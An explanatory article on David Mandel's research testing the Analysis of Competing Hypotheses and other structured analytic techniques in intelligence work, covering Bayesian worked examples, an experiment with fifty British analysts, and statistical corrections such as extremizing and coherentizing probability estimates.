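# David Mandel's research on structured analytic techniques and the accuracy of intelligence analysts

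## How intelligence agencies adopted techniques that had hardly been tested, 1999 to 2018

David R. Mandel is a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada (DRDC), the research agency of Canada's defence department. With colleagues including Mandeep Dhami, Christopher Karvetski and Daniel Irwin, he has tested whether the methods that intelligence agencies teach their analysts make judgments more accurate. In their experiments, the best-known method, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), did not improve accuracy, but correcting and averaging the analysts' probability estimates afterwards did.

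A probability judgment is an analyst's statement of how likely something is, for example that a neighbouring army will attack before winter or that a detained man belongs to an insurgent group. American analysts usually give it in words that stand for ranges of numbers. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets for all American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "very unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent.

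### How to work out a correct probability

Problems suit an experiment when the correct probability follows from the information given. Mandel (2009) used a small one in *Canadian Perspectives*, a talk to a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. A man tests positive for explosive residue. In his area, 10 percent of people are insurgents. The test is positive for 90 percent of insurgents and 40 percent of everyone else. How likely is it that this man is an insurgent?

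Many people's first answer is high, because the test catches nine insurgents in ten. But take 1,000 people from the area. A hundred are insurgents, and 90 of those test positive. Nine hundred are not, and 360 of those test positive too. So 450 people test positive, 90 of them insurgents, and the answer is 90/450, or 20 percent. Bayes's theorem is the general form of this calculation:

P(insurgent | positive) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.45 = 0.20

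The 10 percent is the base rate, which is how common insurgents are before anyone looks at the evidence about this particular man. The positive test result is diagnostic evidence because it is 2.25 times as likely if he is an insurgent (0.9) as if he is not (0.4). It raises the odds that he is an insurgent from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 percent. A test that came out positive equally often in both groups would not change the odds.

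Probabilities should also be consistent with one another, a property that psychologists call coherence. If the probability that the man is an insurgent is 0.20, the probability that he is not must be 0.80. An analyst who answers 0.20 and 0.60 has made a mistake, and a reader can see that without knowing anything about the man. Coherent answers can still be badly wrong, as 0.90 and 0.10 are in this case.

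### From a disputed defector to a directive

The methods that agencies teach for such problems mostly don't use this arithmetic. A structured analytic technique (SAT) is a step-by-step procedure meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. The idea owes most to Richards Heuer, who spent 24 years in the CIA's operations branch before moving to its analytic side in 1975.

*Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a CIA obituary by Heuer's former colleague James Bruce, traces ACH to a dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected. One CIA officer had written a thousand-page argument that the KGB had sent Nosenko to deceive the Americans, and another had written a rebuttal. Heuer found the first persuasive and later found the rebuttal more so, and he began to wonder how two opposing arguments could both look so well founded. He decided that each officer had picked evidence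 to suit a conclusion, as a lawyer does in a brief. To prevent this, he had analysts compare all the evidence with all the explanations at once.

Bruce also describes a success. Soon after the CIA first ran a course on deception, one of its graduates applied the method to a fire at Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The graduate concluded that the Libyans had staged the loss, which other American analysts had believed was real. This is a single case, and Bruce does not report how often the method led analysts to wrong conclusions.

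*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) explained the method to a wide readership and surveyed the mental shortcuts that psychologists had catalogued since the 1970s. SATs remained optional for a few years. Official reviews then partly blamed analysts' reasoning for both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which rested on a mistaken estimate of Iraqi weapons, and reform followed.

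The US Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. In *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart, a scholar of intelligence studies, reads the act as a mandate to use SATs, as do many others. Strictly, the act required agencies to carry out "alternative" or "red-team" analysis, in which someone argues against the prevailing view, and SATs were the obvious way to comply. The CIA's training school issued a handbook of SATs, *A Tradecraft Primer*, the following year, and the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a companion volume for its own courses, also called *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008).

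On 21 June 2007, the Director of National Intelligence, J.M. McConnell, issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which set common standards for analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* quotes its requirement that assessments be objective and not distorted to suit a policy. Pigg (2009), in *IC Directive # 203 and USMC Intelligence*, describes how the Marine Corps adopted the standards together with a programme for grading its own work against them. The version that replaced the directive in 2015 requires analysts to use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". ODNI names no particular technique there, though Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock take the phrase to mean SATs. Britain and other allies made similar reforms, and by 2013 the British defence ministry had its own handbook,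 which recommended ACH.

Evidence that the techniques worked had little to do with their adoption. Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that SATs spread because prominent people in the most powerful agency endorsed them and no other agency wanted to fall behind. Adoption also had a bureaucratic benefit, because after two public failures an agency that trained everyone in SATs could cite the training as proof of rigour, whether or not its judgments improved.

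### How an analyst carries out ACH

Heuer divides the procedure into eight steps. The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the matter differently, and then lists the evidence and arguments that bear on them. In the third step, the analyst draws a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the items of evidence down the side, and works along each row, judging how consistent that item is with every hypothesis before moving to the next row. Working by row makes the analyst ask whether an item distinguishes between the hypotheses at all, instead of building a case for a single hypothesis by working down its column.

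Next the analyst refines the matrix, rewording hypotheses and removing evidence that fits all of them equally well. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) gives an example of evidence that might deserve removal: a government that recalls its diplomats may be planning a war or hoping to prevent one. In the fifth step the analyst ranks the hypotheses, looking for reasons to reject them. In the sixth the analyst checks how much the ranking depends on a few items that could be mistaken or planted. The analyst then reports the likelihood of every hypothesis, not just the most likely one, and finally lists future events that would show the conclusion needs revising.

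In the version with numbers, each cell of the matrix takes a rating from −2 (highly inconsistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to 2 (highly consistent). The ranking then rests on the inconsistency score, the sum of a hypothesis's negative ratings. Positive ratings do not enter it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami illustrate the effect with two hypotheses and five items of evidence:

| Item of evidence | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
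|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Inconsistency score | −2 | −1 |
| Sum of all ratings | 6 | 0 |

B wins because less evidence counts against it, even though four of the five items fit A very well and almost nothing supports B. If the analyst had added up every rating, A would have led by six points. Adding up the ratings doesn't follow Bayes's theorem either, but it avoids discarding most of them.

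Mandel and his co-authors suspect that the idea behind this scoring rule came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal laws. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes the claim, so it makes sense to give more weight to evidence against such a law. An intelligence question is usually about one state of affairs, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon. A single report can rarely refute such a claim outright, because the report might be wrong or planted. Supporting evidence can also be informative, because if a report is much more likely when the weapons programme exists than when it does not, it raises the probability that the programme exists, as the residue test did for the insurgent.

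### The objections of 2018

Besides the scoring rule, Mandel and Tetlock criticized the instructions for never defining "consistent", the word on which the whole matrix depends. One analyst may take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. In the residue test, the first probability is 0.90 and the second is 0.20, so two careful analysts could put ratings of opposite sign in the same cell. Others might ask only whether the evidence looks typical of the hypothesis. This shortcut, called "representativeness", is one of the sources of error that Heuer had hoped to guard against.

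The complaint is somewhat too strong. The British handbook tells analysts to ask how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, which is the right question and provides a probability used in Bayes's theorem. But its advice on using the answers is vague, little more than to pay most attention to the most diagnostic items.

The technique has no step for considering base rates. In the insurgent example, a positive test is highly consistent with the man being an insurgent, so nothing counts against that hypothesis. The test is less consistent with his being innocent, and might be scored 0 or −1 for that hypothesis. At best the two hypotheses tie, and at worst the insurgent hypothesis comes out ahead, although innocence is four times as likely. An analyst could add the base rate as another row, but a scale from −2 to 2 has no fixed way of expressing odds of nine to one. The National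 Research Council raised this objection in 2011, seven years before Mandel and Tetlock's article, and added that including many improbable hypotheses in the matrix can make a favoured one look better than it should.

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock criticised SATs in general in *Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (2017), which appeared in a 2018 journal issue. They argue that most biases have an opposite, and that trainers warn analysts about only one of the pair. An analyst warned about overconfidence, for example, may simply lower every probability a little, which helps if the analyst was overconfident and does harm otherwise. Such harm was a real possibility, because Mandel and the former intelligence manager Alan Barnes had found Canadian forecasts to be underconfident. Warnings about confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for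 what one already believes, could likewise lead to endless second-guessing. Since the agencies were not measuring either error, they could not tell when training had overcorrected.

The other half of the article is about noise, the unsystematic scatter that appears when different people, or one person on different days, judge the same evidence differently. A matrix leaves room for noise, even though it looks like a way to reduce it, because each cell needs a subjective rating and each decision about what to list or delete is also subjective. Chang and colleagues imagine three analysts who read the evidence alike. All of them agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, which gives A a score of −5, and that three items count against B. But each analyst decides whether each of those three items takes one point or two from B. The first scores B at −6, which puts A ahead. The second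 scores it at −5, which makes a tie. The third scores it at −3, which puts B ahead. (The published text reverses the first and last results, but the arithmetic is clear enough.) A minister who consulted all three would hear three different conclusions from people with no real disagreement about the facts.

This shows that a matrix can create noise, but not that analysts working without one produce less. Errors in separate cells will sometimes cancel out, though this is less likely when they come from one habit that affects the whole matrix, such as a reluctance ever to write −2. Chang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had tested whether breaking a problem into rows and columns adds noise or removes it, but they suspected that it adds some.

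### The defence, and the evidence behind it

Heuer had sensible reasons for wanting the analysis on paper. People attend to whatever is vivid, or to whatever they read first or last, and a written list keeps the dull items in view. People also tend to stop at the first explanation that seems good enough, which is harder to do when four others are listed beside it. These reasons do not depend on the scoring rule, so Mandel's arithmetic does not weaken them.

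In a related defence, *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that the main value of the techniques is that others can inspect the analyst's reasoning. A matrix leaves a record that reviewers can check once the outcome is known, and analysts can learn from the result. He thinks this is worth having even where the gain in accuracy is modest. His point about record-keeping is fair, but it would apply to any method in which analysts had to write down their reasons, including one in which they gave base rates and probabilities.

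Many in the agencies thought that SATs might be imperfect but were surely better than nothing. Mandel and Tetlock thought this was probably false. It assumes that an analyst without a technique relies on intuition, but such an analyst may well be reasoning carefully, and a badly designed procedure could interrupt that reasoning. The procedure could also make people more confident in a conclusion than the evidence allows, because the conclusion came from a matrix. On Mandel and Tetlock's account, analysts still use intuition when they fill in the matrix's cells.

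Heuer did not see much need for a test. He had urged the agencies to pay for research on how analysts reason, yet when members of an association of intelligence educators proposed in August 2010 that someone test ACH, he asked by email whether "common sense judgment" was not enough to show that weighing inconsistent evidence improves analysis. He wrote that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that failed to reproduce exactly how analysts use the method. Mandel returned to this email in a 2020 essay on Heuer, *The occasional maverick of analytic tradecraft*, which also cites Richard Feynman's lecture on "cargo cult science", work that has the outward form of science without its habit of checking. He and Tetlock had earlier called Heuer's stance a case of the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in other people than in oneself. Heuer's worry about realism was legitimate,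 since an artificial task may miss what makes a method useful at work, but he took it as a reason to do without experiments when it was a reason to run better ones.

Some tests did exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) cites one from 2000 in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared structured methods with less formal ones and reported that the structured methods did significantly better. In 2008 Paul Lehner and colleagues gave an analytic problem to 24 people, some of them experienced analysts, to test whether ACH reduced confirmation bias. They found that it did among participants without analytic experience, but not among the analysts. Because the small group was split by experience and again by method, the study could have missed a real benefit to the analysts, and the benefit to the others could have been due to chance. Reducing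 confirmation bias also does not necessarily make answers more accurate.

Other studies from this period provided no stronger evidence. One from 2008 had no control group, and one from 2012 lacked a suitable one. In 2014 Kristan Wheaton reported that participants who did not use ACH at all were the most accurate, but he gave too few details to judge the result.

In a 2017 review of twelve core techniques, Coulthart concluded from this literature that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami called this conclusion unwarranted because the studies had weak designs and mixed findings. Coulthart had been more cautious in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, the research behind the review, where he described his evaluation as "a modest attempt".

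People sympathetic to SATs also noticed the lack of testing. One was James Bruce, who also wrote warmly of Heuer. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) observed that the agencies were promoting the techniques hard but had made little effort to find out whether they improved analysis. They ran a pilot study in which they interviewed practitioners and read a sample of finished intelligence reports, and the reports that drew on SATs did well. The agencies did not fund a continuation. Even a larger study of this kind would have graded the quality of the written reasoning, not the accuracy of the probabilities. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami designed their experiment with British analysts to measure that accuracy.

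## The experiment with fifty British analysts, 2018 and 2019

Two papers report this experiment. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the probabilities the analysts gave. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) analysed the written working behind them. Both sets of results come from the same fifty people, so they aren't two independent tests of ACH.

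### The tribe task

The fifty analysts worked for a British intelligence organisation, whose trainers asked them to take part during a scheduled training day. Their average age was 28 and they had worked as analysts for an average of 14 months. The standard deviation was 29 months, so most probably had less experience than the average and a few had years of it.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the analysts to the ACH group. These analysts took the organisation's own half-day ACH course, then did the task on a response sheet that set out the eight steps. The other 25 took the course only after the task. They had blank paper and could use any approach they liked, but their instructions asked them to consider the likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. The seventh step on the ACH sheet used almost the same words.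 Because both groups had this prompting, the experiment tested what the rest of ACH adds to it.

All the analysts read about Zuma, a fictional region with four tribes. Acanda and Conda are hostile, and Bango and Dengo are friendly. A government has detained a randomly chosen man and given him a truth serum, so the analyst can assume he is not lying. The scenario gave the size of each tribe and the percentage of its members with each of twelve features, such as speaking a certain language, and then described the man. The table shows what percentage of each tribe matches him on each feature.

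| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base rate** | 5 | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Under 40 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Uses social media | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Speaks Zebin | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Employed | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Does not practise a religion | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Not from a large family | 75 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Not educated to age 16 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Not of high socio-economic status | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
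| Speaks Zimban | 75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| No political affiliation | 25 | 75 | 25 | 75 |
| Wears traditional clothing | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Not fair-skinned | 75 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| **Correct probability** | 8 | 15 | 46 | 31 |

The last row comes from Bayes's theorem, as in the residue test. Each tribe's figure is its base rate times all twelve percentages, divided by the total of these products for the four tribes. This assumes that the features are independent within a tribe, so that whether a Conda man has a job, for example, is unrelated to his social status.

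An analyst must combine the base rates with the twelve features to get the right answer, Conda. The base rates alone favour Dengo, and the features alone put Acanda first at 36 percent, with Conda second at 33.

After finishing their analysis, all fifty analysts gave the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that the man belonged to each tribe, then that he was friendly and that he was hostile. They also rated how useful each feature had been.

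Mandel and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the probabilities a person gives and the correct ones. Someone who shrugged and answered 25 percent for every tribe would score

MAE = (|0.25 − 0.08| + |0.25 − 0.15| + |0.25 − 0.46| + |0.25 − 0.31|) / 4 = 0.135

Lower scores are better. An analyst who copied the four base rates and ignored everything about the man would score about 0.10, and one who picked numbers at random would score 0.33 on average.

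### Coherence and accuracy

The main results are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where Mandel and colleagues reported them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if ACH had no effect.

| | ACH group | Control group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four tribe probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 (1.56 to 1.97) | 1.54 (1.33 to 1.76) | 0.13 |
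| Sum of friendly and hostile (should be 1) | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.00) | 0.98 (0.90 to 1.04) | – |
| MAE | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.29) | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26) | 0.14 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking | 0.29 (0.02 to 0.55) | 0.24 (−0.08 to 0.55) | 0.78 |
| Chose Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 0.85 |

Analysts in both groups gave "friendly" and "hostile" probabilities that added up to about 1, as they should. When the same people judged the four tribes separately, the total rose to more than 1.5. This is the unpacking effect, the tendency to give the parts of an event more total probability than the event as a whole. Mandel had found it in 2005 among students, whose probabilities for a terrorist attack by Al Qaeda and for one by anybody else added up to 2.4 times the probability they gave for a terrorist attack. The ACH group gave the four tribes 0.82 more total probability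 than the two broad categories, and the control group gave them 0.56 more (p = 0.08).

The analysts may have understood the question as asking only for relative likelihoods, in which case the total wouldn't matter. Mandel and colleagues argued against this because the scale ran from "impossible" to "absolutely certain" and the four questions came one after another, which usually makes people more coherent. They also checked the rankings, since ACH is mainly a method for ranking hypotheses. Both groups ranked the tribes poorly, and ACH made no detectable difference.

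The experiment found no benefit in coherence or accuracy. Mandel and colleagues also wrote that ACH had a small detrimental effect on some measures, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. The control group did better on the total and on MAE, but differences this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if ACH had no effect. The sample was also too small to settle the matter. If ACH did cause a difference in accuracy as large as the one observed, an experiment with 25 people per group would detect it only about a third of the time.

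The confidence interval for the difference in MAE runs from −0.02 to 0.11, where positive numbers mean that analysts using ACH had larger errors. ACH might have made these analysts a good deal less accurate, or made almost no difference, but it is unlikely to have reduced their average error by more than 0.02. The choice of tribe is much less informative, because with nine correct answers against eight, the true effect could plausibly be 25 percentage points in either direction.

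One significant difference between the groups was in the kind of error they made, rather than the amount. Probabilities that were too high overall accounted for 73 percent of the error in the ACH group and 50 percent in the control group (p = 0.04). When Mandel and colleagues adjusted every analyst's four answers to sum to 1, the difference in MAE between the groups shrank to 0.01. Any disadvantage the ACH group had therefore seems to have come from inflated totals, not from worse judgment about which tribe was more likely.

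Later descriptions of the experiment have been less careful. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe the ACH group as less coherent and marginally less accurate, and count the result among those showing that ACH can make judgments worse. The data on the final probabilities are consistent with ACH making them worse but do not establish that it did.

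### Where ACH helped

ACH did help analysts to recognise which features were useful. Mandel and colleagues had predicted that the row-by-row ratings would have this benefit. They measured a feature's usefulness by its "probability gain", the amount by which learning it improves the chance of guessing a person's tribe correctly. With no information about someone from Zuma, the best guess is Dengo, which is right 45 percent of the time. Learning whether the person is under 40 raises the chance of a correct guess to 58.5 percent, because Bango becomes the best guess for anyone older. Learning how the person dresses leaves the chance at 45 percent.

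The analysts' ratings of usefulness had an average correlation with probability gain of 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the control group. The difference was very large and statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Yet the better ratings did not lead to better answers. Among the controls, people whose ratings followed probability gain more closely tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but in the ACH group the relationship almost vanished (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues offered an explanation, which they called speculative. Working along the rows may show analysts which evidence matters, but they may have no good way to use what they learn. To reach a conclusion, they must combine the evidence down each column using only the inconsistency score, which reduces each item to one of three levels.

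This explanation is plausible, but the finding it is meant to explain is uncertain. With 25 people in each group, correlations of −0.42 and −0.10 are not reliably different from each other, and the researchers wanted to see the result repeated. Probability gain is also an imperfect guide to this problem because it measures each feature alone. Between Conda and Dengo, ten of the twelve features cancel out exactly. The other two, traditional clothing and skin colour, put Conda ahead, but both have a probability gain of zero. An analyst could therefore have rated every feature correctly by this measure and dismissed the two that decided between the leading tribes.

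### What the analysts wrote down

The analysts' written working raises another problem for the explanation. Dhami and colleagues found that only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group chose their most likely tribe by counting inconsistent evidence alone, as the course had taught them. Nineteen added up both consistent and inconsistent evidence, and one counted only consistent evidence. The inconsistency rule can hardly have harmed the answers of the 20 who didn't follow it, but a coarse rating scale might have, since all 25 used one.

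The analysts' departure from the rule was arguably sensible, because it kept information that ACH throws away. Their scoring was harder to defend, since only 1 of the 25 applied the ratings consistently from one item of evidence to the next. Of the 9 controls who awarded points and left working clear enough to check, 4 were consistent. Without a definition of "inconsistent", analysts had to invent a threshold and remember it through 48 cells. Across both groups, 4 of the 5 consistent scorers picked Conda, compared with 9 of the 29 inconsistent ones, but five people are too few to show that consistency made the difference.

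The clearest sign that ACH did harm was in the use of base rates. Three of the ACH analysts (12 percent) took them into account, compared with 13 of the controls (52 percent), a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the likely cause is ACH itself, which has no step for base rates. This is stronger evidence of harm than anything in the final probabilities, but the harm was to a step in the reasoning. The controls did not choose the right tribe more often, perhaps because many of those who noticed the base rates did not know how to combine them with the other information.

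The ACH group was more thorough on other points. Twenty-three of its members listed all twelve features, compared with 17 of the controls. Fifteen checked whether their conclusion would hold if a critical item changed, compared with one control, and 20 took some account of how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with eight controls.

Heuer designed ACH to counter confirmation bias, but the untrained analysts showed little of it. All 25 identified the four hypotheses. Dhami and colleagues could classify how 20 of them combined evidence. Of these, 16 used evidence both for and against each tribe, and only 4 relied on supporting evidence alone. Fourteen of the 25 drew a matrix on their own, with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. If untrained analysts already work this way, ACH training has less to add than its designers supposed.

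The analysts' written working is also relevant to Gustafson's argument that structured techniques are valuable because reviewers can inspect the reasoning. In the ACH group, 16 of the 25 analysts reached a conclusion that matched their own matrix. The other nine did not, so a reviewer would have learned little from their matrices about why they reached their conclusions. All 16 analysts in the control group whose working allowed the comparison reached a conclusion that agreed with it.

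### Objections to the experiment

Both papers concede that real intelligence problems rarely come with the experiment's exact percentages, complete list of hypotheses and truth serum. They argue that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one, where sources may lie and evidence may be missing.

The reply is only partly convincing. Some of the benefits that Heuer claimed could not have appeared in Zuma, because the scenario named all four hypotheses and the truth serum ruled out deception. ACH might still help analysts think of hypotheses or suspect deception in other tasks. The reply is convincing on whether ACH helps people weigh evidence they already have, because the task was a fair and relatively easy test of that. Karvetski and Mandel later accepted that exact numbers may have limited how far the result applies, and they designed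 a task with vaguer evidence.

A related problem is that the experiment used a single case with a single set of correct answers. The case had unequal base rates, which exposed a known weakness of ACH. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the method departs from Bayes's theorem when base rates are unequal, and ACH would have done better on a case with equal ones. The correct answers also depend on treating the features as independent, which is doubtful for employment and social status. The researchers defend the assumption by noting that no analyst's working mentioned any connection between features. The working shows how the analysts saw the problem, and independence was the natural reading because the scenario gave no information about connections.

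The groups were small partly because the organisation changed its training programme, which prevented the researchers from collecting more data. The difficulty of the task made the small sample a bigger problem. The psychologist Jonathan Baron scaled each analyst's four probabilities to sum to 1, then compared them with the same numbers shuffled at random among the tribes. The average error was 0.13 for the real answers and 0.16 for the shuffled ones. Mandel and colleagues concluded that the answers contained very little information about which tribe was likelier, which made any difference between the groups hard to detect.

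Four in five analysts ignored ACH's central rule after a half-day course, so defenders of ACH could also say that the experiment never tested it. Dhami and colleagues agree that they studied ACH as analysts practise it, and that it still needs testing as designed. They point out that analysts often depart from the method. An earlier study found that army intelligence officers resisted ACH even after training and repeated instructions, and the British defence ministry's handbook has analysts add up scores for how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis instead of following Heuer's rule. A test of what analysts do after the course is more relevant to an agency deciding whether to pay for it than a test of ACH as designed.

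Following the rule faithfully would not have helped much in Zuma anyway. Suppose an analyst rates a feature −2 for any tribe in which 10 percent of people match the man, −1 where 25 percent do, and 0 or higher otherwise. Every tribe then has an inconsistency score of −7. If the analyst also gives −1 for 40 percent, Dengo falls to −9 and comes last, although it is the second most likely tribe. Of the 25 ACH analysts, 20 left at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 controls who had ranked all four. Applying Bayes's theorem to the same numbers gives a clear order, though a defender of ACH might fairly complain that the researchers had built a problem in which ACH's arithmetic could find no differences between the tribes.

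Mandel and colleagues suspected that the poor performance of both groups might matter more than the comparison between them. The average control analyst, with an MAE of 0.21, did worse than someone who answered 25 percent for every tribe, and had about twice the error of someone who copied the base rates from the scenario. The researchers warned against generalising from one small group of mostly inexperienced people. But these analysts had accurate and complete information, which they would seldom have at work, and most still could not turn it into sound probabilities, with or without ACH.

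## Training analysts, correcting their probabilities and averaging them, 2013 to 2024

An agency whose analysts struggle to combine evidence, as the fifty British analysts did, could teach them the arithmetic or correct their probabilities statistically afterwards. Mandel has tried both. He calls such corrections post-analytic methods, and one of the simplest came from a study of real forecasts.

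### Forecasts that were too cautious

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. In internal drafts written between 2005 and 2011, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability, such as 9/10 for "almost certain". Experts from outside the analysts' division later recorded the outcomes.

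The forecasts were good, with 94 percent on the correct side of 50 percent and a mean Brier score of 0.074. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but including them, with outcomes scored between 0 and 1, raised the mean only to 0.090.

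The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 50 percent, so events rated at 75 percent happen more often than that. People are usually overconfident on hard questions, but these analysts were more cautious on them, and also on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspected that this caution was a professional norm among people who must defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients.

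To correct this, they extremized the forecasts, which means moving them closer to 0 or 1. Their formula turns a forecast *f* into

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where any *a* above 1 makes forecasts more extreme. They tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 worked best. A forecast of 0.75 amounts to odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11.2 to 1, a probability of 0.92. A forecast of 0.5 does not move.

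Extremizing the forecasts shrank the typical gap between them and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Because the unit's scale had only nine points, Mandel and Barnes also tried rounding each corrected forecast to the nearest point on the scale. With both steps, 0.75 became 0.9 and 0.9 became 1, and the gap was 4.6 percentage points. Overall accuracy would improve proportionally less than the gap, because extremizing does not help anyone tell which events will happen. From the components of the Brier score that Mandel and Barnes published, one can calculate that the formula would lower the score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

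They chose an exponent of 2.2 because it suited these forecasts, and they did not test it on new ones, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. They warned other agencies not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. Policymakers who already knew that a unit was underconfident might also be adjusting its forecasts in their heads, and would then correct them twice. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence again in a larger set of forecasts, most of them expressed in words. That is some reason to think the bias is stable enough to correct, though it does not show that 2.2 is the right exponent. Rounding 0.9 up to 1 seems unwise in any case, because it presents a likely event to a minister as certain.

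### Teaching the arithmetic

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 trainees at the Canadian military's intelligence school a short lesson meant to prevent errors caused by forgetting the base rate, which extremizing can't correct. The trainees learned to count people, as in the solution to the residue test, by drawing a tree that splits a round number of people into insurgents and others, then splits each group by test result.

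The trainees solved eight problems before the lesson and eight matched ones straight after it. Each problem described a person from one of two equally large groups. The trainees gave the probability that the person belonged to group A and the probability for group B, then chose between the groups. In one problem, the person had an attribute shared by 42 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B. The correct probabilities are 0.42/0.44, or about 0.95, for group A and 0.05 for group B. Someone who confuses these with the probability of having the attribute in each group would answer 0.42 and 0.02, which add up to 0.44 instead of 1.

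On the problems where this confusion would make the total too low, the trainees' totals averaged 0.83 before the lesson and 0.95 after it. On the problems where it would make the total too high, their totals were close to 1 both before and after, so the lesson had not simply taught them to write bigger numbers. The share of trainees who always chose the group they had called more likely rose from 53 to 83 percent.

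This is encouraging, but Mandel compared the same people before and after training, without an untrained group for comparison. Practice on eight very similar problems could account for part of the improvement. He did not test whether the improvement lasted, although he cites experiments by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer in which the benefit of similar lessons lasted five weeks or more. The lesson covered base rates, but the two groups described in each test problem were the same size, so a trainee who ignored base rates would have scored just as well.

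Some Canadian intelligence courses adopted the lesson, but Mandel thought Bayes's theorem was of limited use to working analysts for the time being, because they rarely receive evidence with percentages attached and usually report their conclusions in words.

### Making the numbers add up

Coherentization replaces a person's probabilities with the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which sum to 1.2. The nearest set that sums to 1 comes from taking 0.05 off each, leaving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. "Nearest" here refers to ordinary straight-line distance, extended to four numbers:

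d = √(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.1

If subtracting equal amounts would push a probability below zero, a computer can search for the nearest set with no negative probabilities. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, consider defining "nearest" by a measure from information theory instead of straight-line distance. An even simpler correction is to divide each probability by the total, which in this example gives about 0.17, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.25.

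The distance, d, can also indicate how far to trust an analyst. Mandel and colleagues applied coherence weighting to the tribe task by giving each analyst's corrected answers a weight of e^(−5d) in the group average. A perfectly coherent analyst has a weight of 1, and the analyst in the example has a weight of 0.61. An analyst who answers 0.5 for all four tribes has a total of 2, a distance of 0.5 and a weight of 0.08. The 5 sets how sharply the weight falls as incoherence increases, and Mandel and colleagues reported that its exact value made little difference.

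Averaging alone does not remove incoherence. In an example from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, a judge called Chris gives a probability of 0.6 to two events both happening and 0 to one of them happening, and the average of his answers and those of two other judges is also incoherent. If each person's answers are coherent before averaging, the average will be too.

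The correct probabilities must sum to 1, so moving an analyst's answers to the nearest set that sums to 1 brings them closer to the correct probabilities, whatever those are. An agency can therefore make the correction without knowing the answer. In the example, the squared errors against the correct tribe probabilities (0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31) add up to 0.0406 before the correction and 0.0306 after it. The difference equals the square of the distance the correction moved the answers, 0.1².

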